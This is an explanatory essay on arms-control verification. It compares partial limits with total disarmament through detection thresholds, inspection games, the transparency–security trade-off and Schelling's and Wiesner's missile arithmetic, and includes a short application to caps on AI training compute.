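# Partial arms limits under imperfect verification, compared with total disarmament

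## What partial limits, total disarmament, verification and stability mean

Arms agreements restrict the weapons that states may build, keep, test or use. Some limit part of an arsenal and leave the rest lawful, and others abolish a weapon outright. Governments have worried about cheating since nuclear diplomacy began. In January 1946, the first resolution of the UN General Assembly set up a commission to propose inspections and other safeguards against "the hazards of violations and evasions" (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). Eighty years later, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces has expired and nothing has replaced it.

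If two rivals may each keep 1,000 nuclear missiles and one hides fifty more that inspectors miss, the cheater has 1,050 against 1,000, which changes little. If they agree to keep none and inspectors miss the same fifty, the cheater has fifty and the other side has nothing to answer with. Partial limits are therefore much safer if inspectors would miss the same number under either agreement. They might miss fewer under a ban, because finding a single missile on a lorry would prove a violation, whereas under the limit someone would have to show that the missile was in excess of the 1,000 allowed. Which agreement is safer depends on how many fewer missiles inspectors would miss under a ban, what the victim can do once it discovers the cheating, and whether either rival has more reason to fire first.

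### Kinds of agreement

Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003), in *Coming to Terms with Security*, a UN lexicon of the field, distinguish arms control from disarmament. Arms control aims to make unintended war less likely by constraining how states deploy and use their forces, and it need not reduce those forces. Disarmament reduces or abolishes weapons, on the assumption that the weapons themselves are the main source of tension. The two overlap in practice, since a treaty that takes both sides from 2,000 missiles to 1,000 fits either description. Whether a treaty leaves any of the weapons lawful matters more for the problem of cheating than which of the two terms describes it.

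A *partial limit* is an agreement that restricts the number, type or use of a weapon or capability but leaves some of it lawful. One form is the *freeze*, which keeps each party at its current level. In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. A *cap* sets a maximum quantity, such as the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that the New START treaty of 2010 allowed each side. Other partial limits restrict a particular activity. The test ban of 1963 outlawed nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because Washington and Moscow could not agree on the number of on-site inspections for a complete ban.

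A ban on one class of weapon is total for that class but only a partial limit on a country's whole arsenal. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A single such missile would have been a violation, yet four years later the START I treaty still allowed each side 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. The INF record is therefore good evidence of how well inspectors can check a ban, but weak evidence of how states behave when they have no nuclear weapons.

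*Total disarmament* means that every party eliminates a whole category of weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 aims at this for chemical weapons. The closest equivalent for nuclear weapons, where total disarmament is usually called "zero", is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, and its drafters left most verification questions to later negotiation.

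### Monitoring and verification

*Monitoring* is collecting information about what a party is doing. *Verification* is judging from that information whether the party complies. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, places this judgement at the political level but acknowledges using the two words interchangeably, as much of the literature does. The distinction is still useful. For example, a satellite monitors a missile base and photographs a new shed. Analysts compare the picture with other data and conclude that the shed could hold two missiles. A government then decides whether the shed breaks the treaty, and whether to say so. Woolf (2010), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, divides the process into monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution, all of which depend on the treaty's wording, since vague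 wording leaves analysts with nothing definite to look for.

Even with good pictures, states can disagree about whether a treaty has been violated. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States and Russia accused each other of violations and their joint commission failed to settle the dispute. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, find across several treaties that resolving such disputes often depended more on politics than on technique.

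Monitoring relies on three main tools:

- *Declarations* are a party's own reports of the number, type and location of its weapons and facilities. A *declared site* is a facility that a party has reported and opened to monitoring; all others are undeclared.
- *National technical means* are the satellites, sensors and other intelligence that a state uses without the other side's help.
- *On-site inspections* are visits of limited length by trained teams, on a schedule, at short notice, or, in a *challenge inspection*, to investigate a suspected violation.

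Mayhew and colleagues write that none of these is a "golden key" and that they work by supporting one another. A declaration gives inspectors a number to check, and satellites cover the places and days that inspectors do not. Even together, these methods do not eliminate missed violations, false alarms or delay.

### Why no tool gives certainty

A *missed violation* is a breach that monitoring fails to reveal. Inspectors usually start from what a state declares, and a cheater leaves things out. Mayhew and colleagues therefore distinguish a declaration's correctness (whether what the state reported is accurate) from its completeness (whether the state reported everything). Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on declared material at declared facilities in Iraq, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Ifft notes that inspectors uncovered most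 of it only with the access they gained after the Gulf War. In his other examples, the discovery came from outside the inspection system. A dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and Soviet anthrax production came to light after a leak killed people living nearby.

The anthrax case shows little about inspections, since the Biological Weapons Convention provided for none. We also can't calculate the rate of missed violations from a list of discovered ones, because nobody knows how many remain hidden. The most encouraging case is South Africa, which dismantled its nuclear weapons and then let the IAEA go anywhere at any time. The agency could reconstruct the programme's past and account for it, but it was working with a government that wanted the inspectors to succeed, which it could not expect from a state that was cheating.

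Several tools together are more likely to expose a hidden missile than one alone, provided the missile has to pass all of them. If three tools each have an independent 30 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so together they expose it about two times in three. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that someone who can choose among several ways to cheat will take the one least likely to be detected, so the whole system is roughly as good as its weakest part. If only one of the three tools can check a particular hiding place, a missile hidden there has a 30 percent chance of being exposed.

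A *false alarm* is the opposite error, in which monitoring points to a violation that does not exist. Ifft recalls "Curveball", the informant whose claims about Iraqi weapons caused such trouble in 2003, and the long effort to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles left, even though Scuds are large and inspectors had unlimited access. False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the monitoring is good. In an invented example, inspectors watch 1,000 sites, ten of which hide violations, and their sensors flag 90 percent of the violating sites and 5 percent of the compliant ones. The sensors flag nine violating sites and about fifty compliant ones, so fewer than one alarm in six is real. The same effect appears whenever violations are rare. Making the sensors less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more violations go undetected.

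Some people overstate what monitoring can detect, and others understate it. *SIPRI's Verification*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm peace research institute, criticized both enthusiasts who boasted that satellites could read car number plates and "professional fear-mongers" who invented bizarre ways to evade any monitoring.

Delay can make even a correct finding useless. A challenge inspection is meant to be quick, but *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and VERTIC, a verification centre in London, lists several causes of delay. A treaty body may have to approve the request, the team has to travel and gain entry, and the accused state can obstruct at every step. Ifft cites the long wait before UN inspectors could investigate the first allegations of chemical weapons use in Syria.

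How much delay matters depends on how fast a cheater can move. *Breakout* is a secret or open move beyond the limit, fast enough to gain an advantage before others respond. *Breakout time* is the time between a party's decision to violate and its reaching the forbidden capability. The *response window* is the time others have to detect a violation and act before the violator's gain becomes irreversible. If a state needs twelve months to build a usable force and its rivals notice after five, they have seven months left to respond. If they notice in the thirteenth month, they may be too late to reverse the gain.

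For this reason practitioners do not require certainty. UNIDIR and VERTIC call perfect verifiability unachievable and unnecessary. Their test is whether the system has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for others to act. Woolf describes much the same standard in past American practice. A *militarily significant violation* is one large enough to change the outcome of a war or crisis, and how large that is depends on the opponent's forces. Fifty hidden missiles are probably not significant against an opponent with 1,000 and almost certainly are against an opponent with none, so the same verification system could pass the test under a limit of 1,000 missiles and fail it under a total ban.

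### Two kinds of stability

An arms agreement can be "stable" in two senses. *Agreement stability* means that each party would rather comply than cheat or leave, given what it expects the others to do. *Crisis stability* means that neither side gains by striking first when war seems possible.

The second idea owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that the fear of a surprise attack could itself cause one. If each side's weapons can destroy the other's on the ground, each has a reason to shoot first, and each knows that the other does too. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, cautions that the technical balance of forces is only part of this. Crisis stability requires missiles that can survive an attack, but panic, bad advice or a misread signal can still lead leaders to fire first. Acton also distinguishes *arms race stability*, which means that fear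 of a surprise attack gives neither side a reason to build more weapons.

Critics have long objected that wars start over politics and that the layout of missile forces decides little. Acton agrees that wars start over politics, but replies that Schelling's point was about what happens once politics has already gone badly wrong. Gavin (2026) goes further in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, noting that in the summer of 1961 Schelling was advising President Kennedy to plan for limited nuclear strikes as a way of bargaining over Berlin, which is hard to reconcile with wanting both sides to feel safe. That is a fair criticism of Schelling's advice and of the idea that governments always want crisis stability, but it does not undermine the definition.

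An agreement can have one kind of stability without the other. Suppose two rivals each keep 100 missiles in fixed silos, with ten warheads on every missile. Each side can count the other's silos by satellite and would respond to any new one by building its own, so neither gains by cheating and the agreement holds. But it is dangerous in a crisis, because whoever fires first comes out far ahead. If two warheads are enough to destroy a silo, an attacker can target all 100 of the other side's silos with 200 warheads, using only 20 of its missiles and keeping 80 in reserve.

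If the same number of missiles, with one warhead each, were on submarines that nobody could find, neither side would gain by striking first. But if inspectors couldn't enter the missile factories and each government suspected the other of storing spares, each would rather leave the treaty than risk falling behind. The agreement would fail, although neither side would immediately have a new reason to attack. Something like this happened in 2019, when the INF Treaty ended and the United States and Russia kept their missile submarines at sea.

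### Limits on AI training compute

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. A cap might forbid any training run above 10^25 FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a common data-centre processor) with the same computing speed. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, so 10,000 of them running at 40 percent of that rate would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats large training runs as a rough proxy for dangerous development, because it is unclear how to separate dangerous AI development from safe development. Limiting these runs raises the same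 question as limiting missiles. Under a cap, smaller runs stay lawful, so a forbidden run can hide among permitted ones on identical chips. Under a ban on all AI training, a single hidden cluster is proof of cheating, but it may also give its owner a lead that nobody else is allowed to match. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that, for stability, the best agreement is the one that adds least to the first defector's chance of winning the race, although an agreement that removes more of the risk of catastrophe also gives each side more to lose by leaving.

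## When detection and response are enough to deter cheating

Suppose a government that has signed an arms agreement would gain G from a violation that nobody discovers and lose L if others caught it, and that the chance of their catching it is p. On average, cheating brings the government (1 − p)G − pL. If complying counts as zero, cheating stops paying when

p ≥ G / (G + L).

Avenhaus (2004) derives the same threshold in *Applications of Inspection Games*, but states it as the highest chance of escape at which a state still complies. Payoffs are measured relative to complying, so L includes any benefits of the agreement that the cheater forfeits.

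Suppose G is 10. If L, the government's loss from getting caught, is 5, its rivals need a 67 percent chance of catching it to deter cheating. They need a 91 percent chance if L is 1, but only 25 percent if L is 30. Rivals who would miss three violations in four can therefore still deter cheating if their response does enough damage. If they would not respond at all, L is zero, and the government loses nothing by trying to cheat, even if it is certain to be caught.

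This arithmetic assumes that punishment always follows detection. If others respond to only a fraction r of the violations they detect, and the cheater otherwise keeps its gain, then p × r has to reach the threshold. With G at 10 and L at 30, a 90 percent chance of detection is far more than enough to deter cheating if a response is certain. If others respond only one time in four, the product is 22.5 percent, which is below the threshold, so the cheater can still expect to gain.

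Inspections can also reduce G. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a US report from 1989, considers how they affect the value of evasion as well as the chance of detection. A state that has to hide a missile factory in a mountain gets fewer missiles for its money. G is also usually smaller under a limit that leaves both sides armed than under a total ban. But nobody can measure G or L precisely, and deterrence depends on a government's own estimate of p, which may be wrong.

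### What happens after detection

In his 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article *After Detection*, Fred Iklé complained that the arms control debate was almost entirely about how to discover violations. To deter cheating, the injured side must also be able to react, politically and legally as well as militarily. A government has little to fear from good inspectors if it expects to talk its rivals out of reacting, or to evade or tolerate their countermeasures. Iklé later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Presidents Nixon and Ford, and Arms Control Wonk's *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?* (2011) describes him as a thoughtful sceptic of arms control.

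His earlier paper, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), divides the possible consequences of detection into four kinds: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and military measures that go further. These differ greatly in how much they add to L. Bad publicity may barely hurt a closed regime. Restoration deprives the violator of the agreement's benefits, but these may be small, and the violator may keep its head start while the other side catches up. If the violator never valued the agreement highly, its rivals probably have to go beyond restoration to deter it.

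Iklé worried that democracies would explain a violation away. They might do so because the evidence is usually incomplete and partly secret, so officials can always wait for more. Ministers who signed the treaty would also have to admit that their policy had failed, then ask voters to pay for weapons that the treaty was supposed to make unnecessary. Eugene Rostow, who ran the US arms control agency in 1981, promised to seek verification provisions that would make ambiguous cases less likely, but conceded that ambiguity could never be eliminated. In October 1983, Clark sent President Reagan a senator's article on the implications of Soviet non-compliance, with a White House memo titled *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?* (Clark 1983).

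The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute critical of arms control, claims that this reluctance is typical. It says Washington avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. That is too sweeping, since the United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of breaking it. But a cheater may need only a few years of argument about the evidence to use up the response window.

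A credible response is one that the injured side can carry out and would prefer to letting the violation pass. Threatening war over a small violation isn't credible, because the injured side would rather let the violation pass. Suppose the threatened response would impose a loss of 30 on the violator, but the violator sees only a 10 percent chance that it will follow detection. If G is 10, monitoring alone can't deter the violation, because even certain detection makes p × r only 10 percent, below the required 25 percent. A response that was certain to follow detection would deter the violation at a detection rate of 67 percent, even if it imposed a loss of only 5. It therefore helps to prepare modest measures in advance, such as a production line that can restart quickly or an understanding with allies about what counts as a violation.

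The historical evidence on responses to violations is hard to use for judging deterrence. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines Iklé's question through four cases: German violations of the Versailles treaty, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. Its questions include how violators fended off or withstood a response, and whether they cared more about the outcome than the states trying to enforce the agreement did. Deterrence had already failed in all four cases, so they can show why responses fail or succeed after a violation but not how often fear of a response prevented one.

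### Inspection games

So far p has been a fixed number, but in practice it depends on when and where inspectors choose to look and how a potential cheater plans around them. In the early 1960s the US arms control agency commissioned game theorists to study this problem. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, credit the original game to Melvin Dresher and a more general treatment to Michael Maschler. Solving these games means finding an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own.

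Avenhaus illustrates the logic with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. If every passenger paid, the company would save money by sacking its inspectors, and passengers would then stop paying. If nobody paid, inspections would be very profitable, and passengers would start paying again. The equilibrium lies between these extremes. If the fare is 3 euros, the fine 60 euros and the cost of a check 1.50 euros (invented figures), the company checks 5 percent of passengers, so the expected fine equals the fare. In turn, 2.5 percent of passengers travel without a ticket, so the fines just cover the cost of the checks. Some cheating persists because the company would stop checking if everyone paid.

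Arms inspectors have a limited number of visits. In Dresher's game, an inspector spreads a few inspections over a larger number of periods, and the other side knows how many have been used. Suppose there are two months, one inspection and a state that wants to cheat once. An inspection always catches a violation in the same month, and the state loses as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding. If the inspector always came in the same month, the state could safely cheat in the other, so both sides randomize. In equilibrium, the inspector comes in the first month with probability one third, and the state cheats in that month with the same probability. If the state holds back and the inspector comes, the state cheats safely in the second month. Overall, the state cheats in five cases out of nine and gets away with it in four of the nine.

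More inspections greatly reduce the expected gain from cheating. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) gives a general formula for the value of such games. Over twelve months, with the same payoffs, a state facing one inspection can expect to gain 85 percent of what an undetected violation is worth. With six inspections this falls to 18 percent, and with eleven it falls almost to zero. Von Stengel also lets the state violate several times for different rewards, as when a series of small thefts of nuclear material ends with enough for a bomb. The inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so inspectors can follow it even though they rarely know what they have missed.

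Inspectors can do better by announcing how likely a visit is, keeping the dates secret, and sticking to the announced strategy. In Maschler's version, which von Stengel extends, the state then complies as long as any inspections remain. In the two-month example, the inspector would announce a one-third chance of a visit in the first month. At that rate the state is indifferent between cheating and waiting, so a slightly higher rate is enough to make it wait. It cheats only if the inspector uses up the only visit in the first month, so the chance of a violation falls from five ninths to one third. All the remaining violations succeed, however, so the announcement benefits an inspector who would rather prevent violations than catch them. In their survey *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) consider this kind of leadership naturally suited to inspections. It requires others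 to believe the announcement, though, and an inspector facing a state that complies is always tempted to save the cost of a visit.

False alarms make compliance harder to sustain because they reduce the reward for complying: an innocent state may face accusations anyway. If a false alarm happens with probability α and causes the innocent state a loss of F, Avenhaus's condition becomes p ≥ (G + αF)/(G + L). With G at 10, L at 30, F at 20 and α at 10 percent, the minimum p rises from 25 to 30 percent.

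False alarms also give the inspecting side a reason not to inspect. If the other state always complied, inspections would produce nothing but false alarms, but if inspections stopped, the state would cheat. Full compliance is therefore no longer an equilibrium in Avenhaus's model, even when inspections are very good at detecting violations. Suppose that missing a violation is 10 units worse for the inspecting side than catching one, that a false alarm leaves it 1 unit worse off, and that inspections detect 90 percent of violations. The state then cheats about one time in 180 if the false alarm rate is 5 percent, and about one time in 46 if it is 20 percent.

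Here too, the inspecting side can restore compliance by announcing a commitment to verify every time, with methods just sensitive enough that the other side gains nothing by cheating. It has to accept the resulting false alarms. *Statistical criteria for sequential inspector-leadership games* (1992) reaches a similar result for inspections spread over time. Avenhaus recalls that officials often criticized such models for assuming that a state might cheat on a treaty it had ratified. He answers that nobody can show compliance is a state's best choice without working out what would happen if it cheated.

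Avenhaus also considers how fast inspectors find a violation. In one of his models, the cheater gains more the longer the violation stays hidden, and a thorough inspection at the end of the year is sure to reveal it. If a full year of hidden cheating is worth 10 and the penalty for getting caught is 4, the cheater comes out ahead only if the violation stays hidden for more than 0.4 of a year, or about five months. Less thorough inspections during the year are useful if they are likely enough to expose the violation before that point.

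### When monitoring exposes a state to attack

Inspections cost very little compared with weapons, yet rivals don't allow more of them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspections reveal more than violations. An inspector who checks a base for forbidden missiles also learns how the base is defended, so monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side may help it attack the other.

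In their model, one state can arm and the other can watch it, attack it, build weapons of its own or offer it a better settlement of their disputes. The first state decides whether to admit monitors. If it does not, its rival has to rely on satellites, spies and other means of its own. In each period the first state may work secretly on new weapons, which costs it k and succeeds with probability λ. A deal gives it a reward for not doing so. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state will comply if

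[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

G is now how much more the cheater would get from success than from the deal's collapse. S is the total the deal saves the two sides by avoiding an arms race or war, and the first state's reward can be at most S. τ is the chance that its rival notices work that has not yet succeeded. The right side of the inequality is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is the expected loss of the reward. The state also loses the reward if the work succeeds, because it then reveals its new weapons to bargain with them. If S is 1, k is 0.1, λ is 5 percent and G is 7, monitoring has to catch about 21 percent of attempts in each period. If G is 10, it has to catch about 37 percent.

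When satellites and spies can't detect cheating at the required rate, the state has to let monitors in, and the monitoring side must also prefer the deal to an attack that uses what its monitors have learned. Coe and Vaynman call the tension between these two conditions the transparency–security trade-off. Some level of access satisfies both conditions if inspectors learn little beyond whether the state is complying. But if every additional visit reveals many other secrets, there may be no such level, in which case the states arm even though both would prefer a deal. In an extended version where both states can arm and monitor, there is no agreement if the trade-off is too severe for either one.

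If there were no such trade-off, the model implies that states could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was and however slowly the victim could respond. With perfect monitoring, the victim of a violation would be where it would have been without the deal, able to see its rival arming and respond at the same speed, and both sides would have saved money until then. But the proof assumes that very little arming can happen in a single period, so the speed of response can still matter when that assumption fails. A state that could cross the line in one quick step might succeed before the victim could act on even a perfect monitor's warning. The model also assumes that the victim acts on the warning, so it doesn't address Iklé's worry about democracies.

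Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, but he kept obstructing inspectors. He mostly restricted their access to his palaces and the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid exposing a state's other secrets by reporting only whether it complies, but the inspectors in Iraq already worked for the UN.

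Between the world wars, this trade-off affected which weapons states agreed to limit. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, and spies could count them, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers, and conscription let armies expand quickly, so limits on air and land forces would have required inspections. Britain refused them, partly because inspectors would have discovered how small its stocks were and France would have lost faith in British protection. During the Cold War, talks on a nuclear freeze failed in 1964 but SALT I succeeded eight years later, a difference Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites. The INF Treaty became possible after negotiators replaced a proposal for inspections anywhere at any time with narrower ones that protected most military secrets.

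### Objections to the model

The Iraqi case supports the idea of a trade-off better than it supports the model. The model assumes that both sides know how much inspections would endanger the state that admits them. But by Coe and Vaynman's account, Washington was largely unaware of how threatened Saddam felt, so part of the tragedy was a misunderstanding that the model leaves out. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say in a footnote that a modest number would not change the nature of their results, though more of them would make a deal harder to sustain.

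Other scholars think the model starts too late, after rivals have already decided they want a deal. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, asks why adversaries negotiate at all before turning to how they could enforce an agreement. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, sees Cold War arms control as one tool in a wider strategy to prevent war and contain challenges to American and Soviet dominance. On that view, satellites made SALT I possible but do not explain why the two governments wanted it. The National Institute for Public Policy ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals.

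Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that governments usually pursue several at once, as the Nixon administration did with the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A government seeking advantage may refuse even a limit it could verify. Coe and Vaynman reply that even believers in nuclear superiority should want to get it as cheaply as possible, and so should prefer a deal to a race. Their argument holds if the stronger side can trade its advantage for concessions on other disputes, as it can in the model. It is weaker if both sides expect to win the race, because no deal can then give each what it expects.

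Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but we can't infer from this figure how much of the spending the trade-off caused, because the races had other causes too.

### Deals that allow some arming

In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman prove that a "partial-investment deal", which lets a state arm some of the time, is possible only under conditions at least as strict as those for a deal that allows no arming. This could look like an argument against partial limits. They reason that a state complies for fear of losing its share of what the deal saves. Those savings are largest when it never arms, because arming is expensive and may provoke a response. A state that is allowed to arm some of the time therefore has less to lose by cheating and less reason to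 comply.

However, "partial" here means that a state works on new weapons in some periods and refrains in others. Arming in the model is all or nothing, so the model can't represent a cap of 100 warheads, and the proof doesn't show that such a cap would be less stable than a ban. In the main article, Coe and Vaynman say that limiting a technically proficient state to 100 nuclear weapons requires less close monitoring than limiting it to none, because cheating would change the balance of power less. They infer this from the role of G in their condition, without modelling different sizes of arsenal. They expect that a model in which states choose how much to arm would give similar results.

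## Why an agreement that leaves weapons in place can tolerate some cheating

Around 1960, in the early years of the long-range missile, American strategists had already made a case for limits that leave weapons in place. It has four premises:

1. Each side keeps enough weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack.
2. A small hidden stock does not let the cheater destroy enough of those weapons to prevent retaliation.
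3. A small violation therefore brings little gain.
4. Inspectors who would miss a small violation are still likely to notice a large one.

The argument works well for large arsenals of weapons that are hard to find or destroy, and badly for small arsenals of exposed ones.

### Schelling's arithmetic

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, calculated how many missiles a surprise attack would take. He supposed that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. So if both sides are limited to 200 missiles, the attacker barely has to cheat, but if the limit is 800, it has to hide 1,600 more, twice its lawful force. The ratio of attacking missiles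 to targets rises because the attacker can't know in advance which shots will miss. It has to aim several at every target, and many of them hit targets that are already destroyed.

Now suppose that each attacking missile destroys its target with probability 0.7 and the victim needs only 10 survivors. Three missiles aimed at each of 1,000 targets leave 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 of them, or 27 on average, and a fourth at each leaves eight. Getting down to 10 takes about 3,900 missiles, so under a cap of 1,000 the attacker has to hide 2,900. Under a cap of 100, it needs about 196 and has to hide only 96. (A formula that allows fractions of a missile gives slightly lower totals, about 3,800 and 190.)

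| Cap for each side | Missiles needed to leave 10 survivors | Hidden missiles needed | Hidden missiles as a share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,900 | 2,900 | 290% |
| 500 | 1,690 | 1,190 | 240% |
| 200 | 530 | 330 | 165% |
| 100 | 196 | 96 | 96% |
| 50 | 74 | 24 | 48% |
| 33 | 33 | 0 | 0% |

At 33 missiles each, either side could disarm the other without breaking the agreement. A cap that leaves weapons in place can therefore still be too low to tolerate any cheating. The figures are averages, and an attacker who wanted to be confident that no more than 10 missiles survived would need more.

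The choice of 10 survivors is a judgement about how many missiles would deter the attacker. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT laboratory director who soon became President Kennedy's science adviser, discussed this question in *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal Daedalus. Some students of Soviet policy believed that the Kremlin would sacrifice a third of its people and most of its cities for world domination. In that case, Wiesner estimated, one or two hundred missiles would have to survive. He thought that the belief that any missiles at all would survive was enough to deter the Soviet leaders, unless they faced a very serious threat. Under a cap of 1,000, the attacker in the example has to hide about 2,900 missiles if the victim needs 10 survivors, but only about 480 if the victim needs 200.

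Large violations are also easier to detect. Wiesner pointed out that inspectors need only be likely to find one or a few hidden missiles if a substantial number exist. Suppose each side has declared where its lawful missiles are, and inspectors have a one in 1,000 chance of finding any particular hidden one. They will find at least one of 2,900 about 95 percent of the time, but at least one of 96 only 9 percent of the time. If deterrence takes a 25 percent chance of detection, as in the earlier example with a loss of 30, these inspectors would deter cheating under the higher cap but not the lower one. This assumes the hiding places are independent, because if the cheater keeps all its hidden missiles in one tunnel, inspectors will find either all of them or none.

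### The Wiesner curve

Wiesner concluded that inspection should grow as arsenals shrink. He wrote in his essay that a system of mutual deterrence could suit any level of inspection, and that better inspection would allow smaller forces. In 1961 he drew this idea as a graph, which Allan Krass reproduces as the "Wiesner curve" in SIPRI's Cold War study of verification. As the number of lawful weapons falls over time towards a small permanent deterrent, the uncertainty about hidden weapons that the parties can accept also falls, and the amount of inspection rises. The axes have no units, so the graph cannot show how many inspectors a cap of 500 requires. It also stops short of zero weapons, but Krass extends it and infers that at zero the parties could accept almost no uncertainty and the inspections would be intolerable.

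Wiesner wanted to resolve a deadlock in negotiations. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament before inspection because it feared that inspectors would locate its military targets while American bombers could still attack them. The United States feared hidden Soviet missiles and wanted inspection first. Wiesner suggested that each side start with 200 to 500 missiles and cut further as inspectors gained experience. With forces that large, a modest inspection effort would be safe enough for the West and less alarming to the Soviet Union.

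He also did not want to go straight to zero because, by his account, physical measurements of past nuclear production could leave between 50 and 500 large weapons unaccounted for. He wanted to keep a small deterrent until people trusted the inspections. In the worked example, 500 extra weapons are far too few to disarm the victim under a cap of 1,000, but more than enough under a cap of 200 if the cheater also has hidden missiles to carry them.

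The curve depends on three assumptions: that distrust between the two sides stays the same at every stage of disarmament, that only violations with military consequences matter, and that those consequences depend on the size of the violation relative to the lawful force. Krass rejects the curve as a general description. It implies that demands for inspection should have fallen as both arsenals grew after 1961, but they became more stringent. Governments also improved the quality of their weapons more than they increased the quantity, which a graph of numbers can't show. And he doubts that distrust would stay constant, because disarmament would either build trust or not get very far.

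These are good reasons not to use the curve to predict what governments will demand, but they are weaker objections to the arithmetic behind it. Politicians may ask for more inspection than military safety requires, as they did in the 1970s and 1980s, and greater trust makes cheating less likely, but neither changes what a hidden missile can do.

### From "adequate" to "effective" verification

Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty was *adequately* verifiable if American intelligence would detect any militarily significant Soviet violation in time for the United States to respond effectively. Applying this standard meant judging what monitoring would reveal, how large a violation had to be to matter, and how long a response would take. A treaty could fail on any one of these. For example, if satellites would reveal 300 new missiles within a month, but the United States needed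 five years to offset them and the Soviet Union could use them within one year, the treaty would not be adequately verifiable despite the early detection.

Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, defended the SALT II treaty of 1979 by arguing that a cheater would face what he called a double bind. Cheating small enough to escape detection would have no military value and so would not be worth the political risk, while anything large enough to matter would be detected in time to respond.

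The double bind works only if any violation large enough to matter is also too large to stay hidden. If inspectors have a one in 1,000 chance of finding each hidden missile, they have a 90 percent chance of exposing a hidden force of about 2,300. Under a cap of 1,000 missiles, a cheater would have to hide 2,900 for the violation to matter, so Brown's reasoning holds. Under a cap of 100, hiding 96 would be enough, and a hidden force of between 96 and 2,300 missiles could well escape detection.

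There was no agreement on how likely detection had to be. Discussing secret nuclear tests, Krass contrasts a government that wants a 90 percent chance of catching a violator with one that expects a 30 percent chance to be enough to deter violations. He finds no objective way to choose between these standards, because the choice depends on how hostile the two sides are and on what each would gain or lose.

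The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Rostow, its first arms control director, proposed starting with strategically significant limits and then working out how to verify them, instead of negotiating only about what satellites could see. The new standard kept the old test of timely detection but added his aim of reducing ambiguity. One advocate of stricter verification wanted positive evidence that the other side was complying, as well as an absence of important violations.

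Krass thinks the new word did little except mark a break with earlier presidents. That is partly fair, since neither word specifies how much cheating is too much. But Krass also notes that a government that accepted only unambiguously verifiable agreements would have to give up on a chemical weapons ban and a complete nuclear test ban.

### Missiles that hit more often or carry more warheads

The results of the worked example depend heavily on accuracy. If each attacking missile destroys its target nine times out of ten instead of seven, the attacker needs 2,000 missiles against the other side's 1,000, so it has to hide 1,000 instead of 2,900. Against 100 it needs only 100, so it does not have to cheat. If misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern around the target and nothing else goes wrong, halving the typical miss distance from the seven-in-ten case makes one missile as effective as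 four. An attacker with 1,000 lawful missiles would then leave only about eight of the other side's 1,000.

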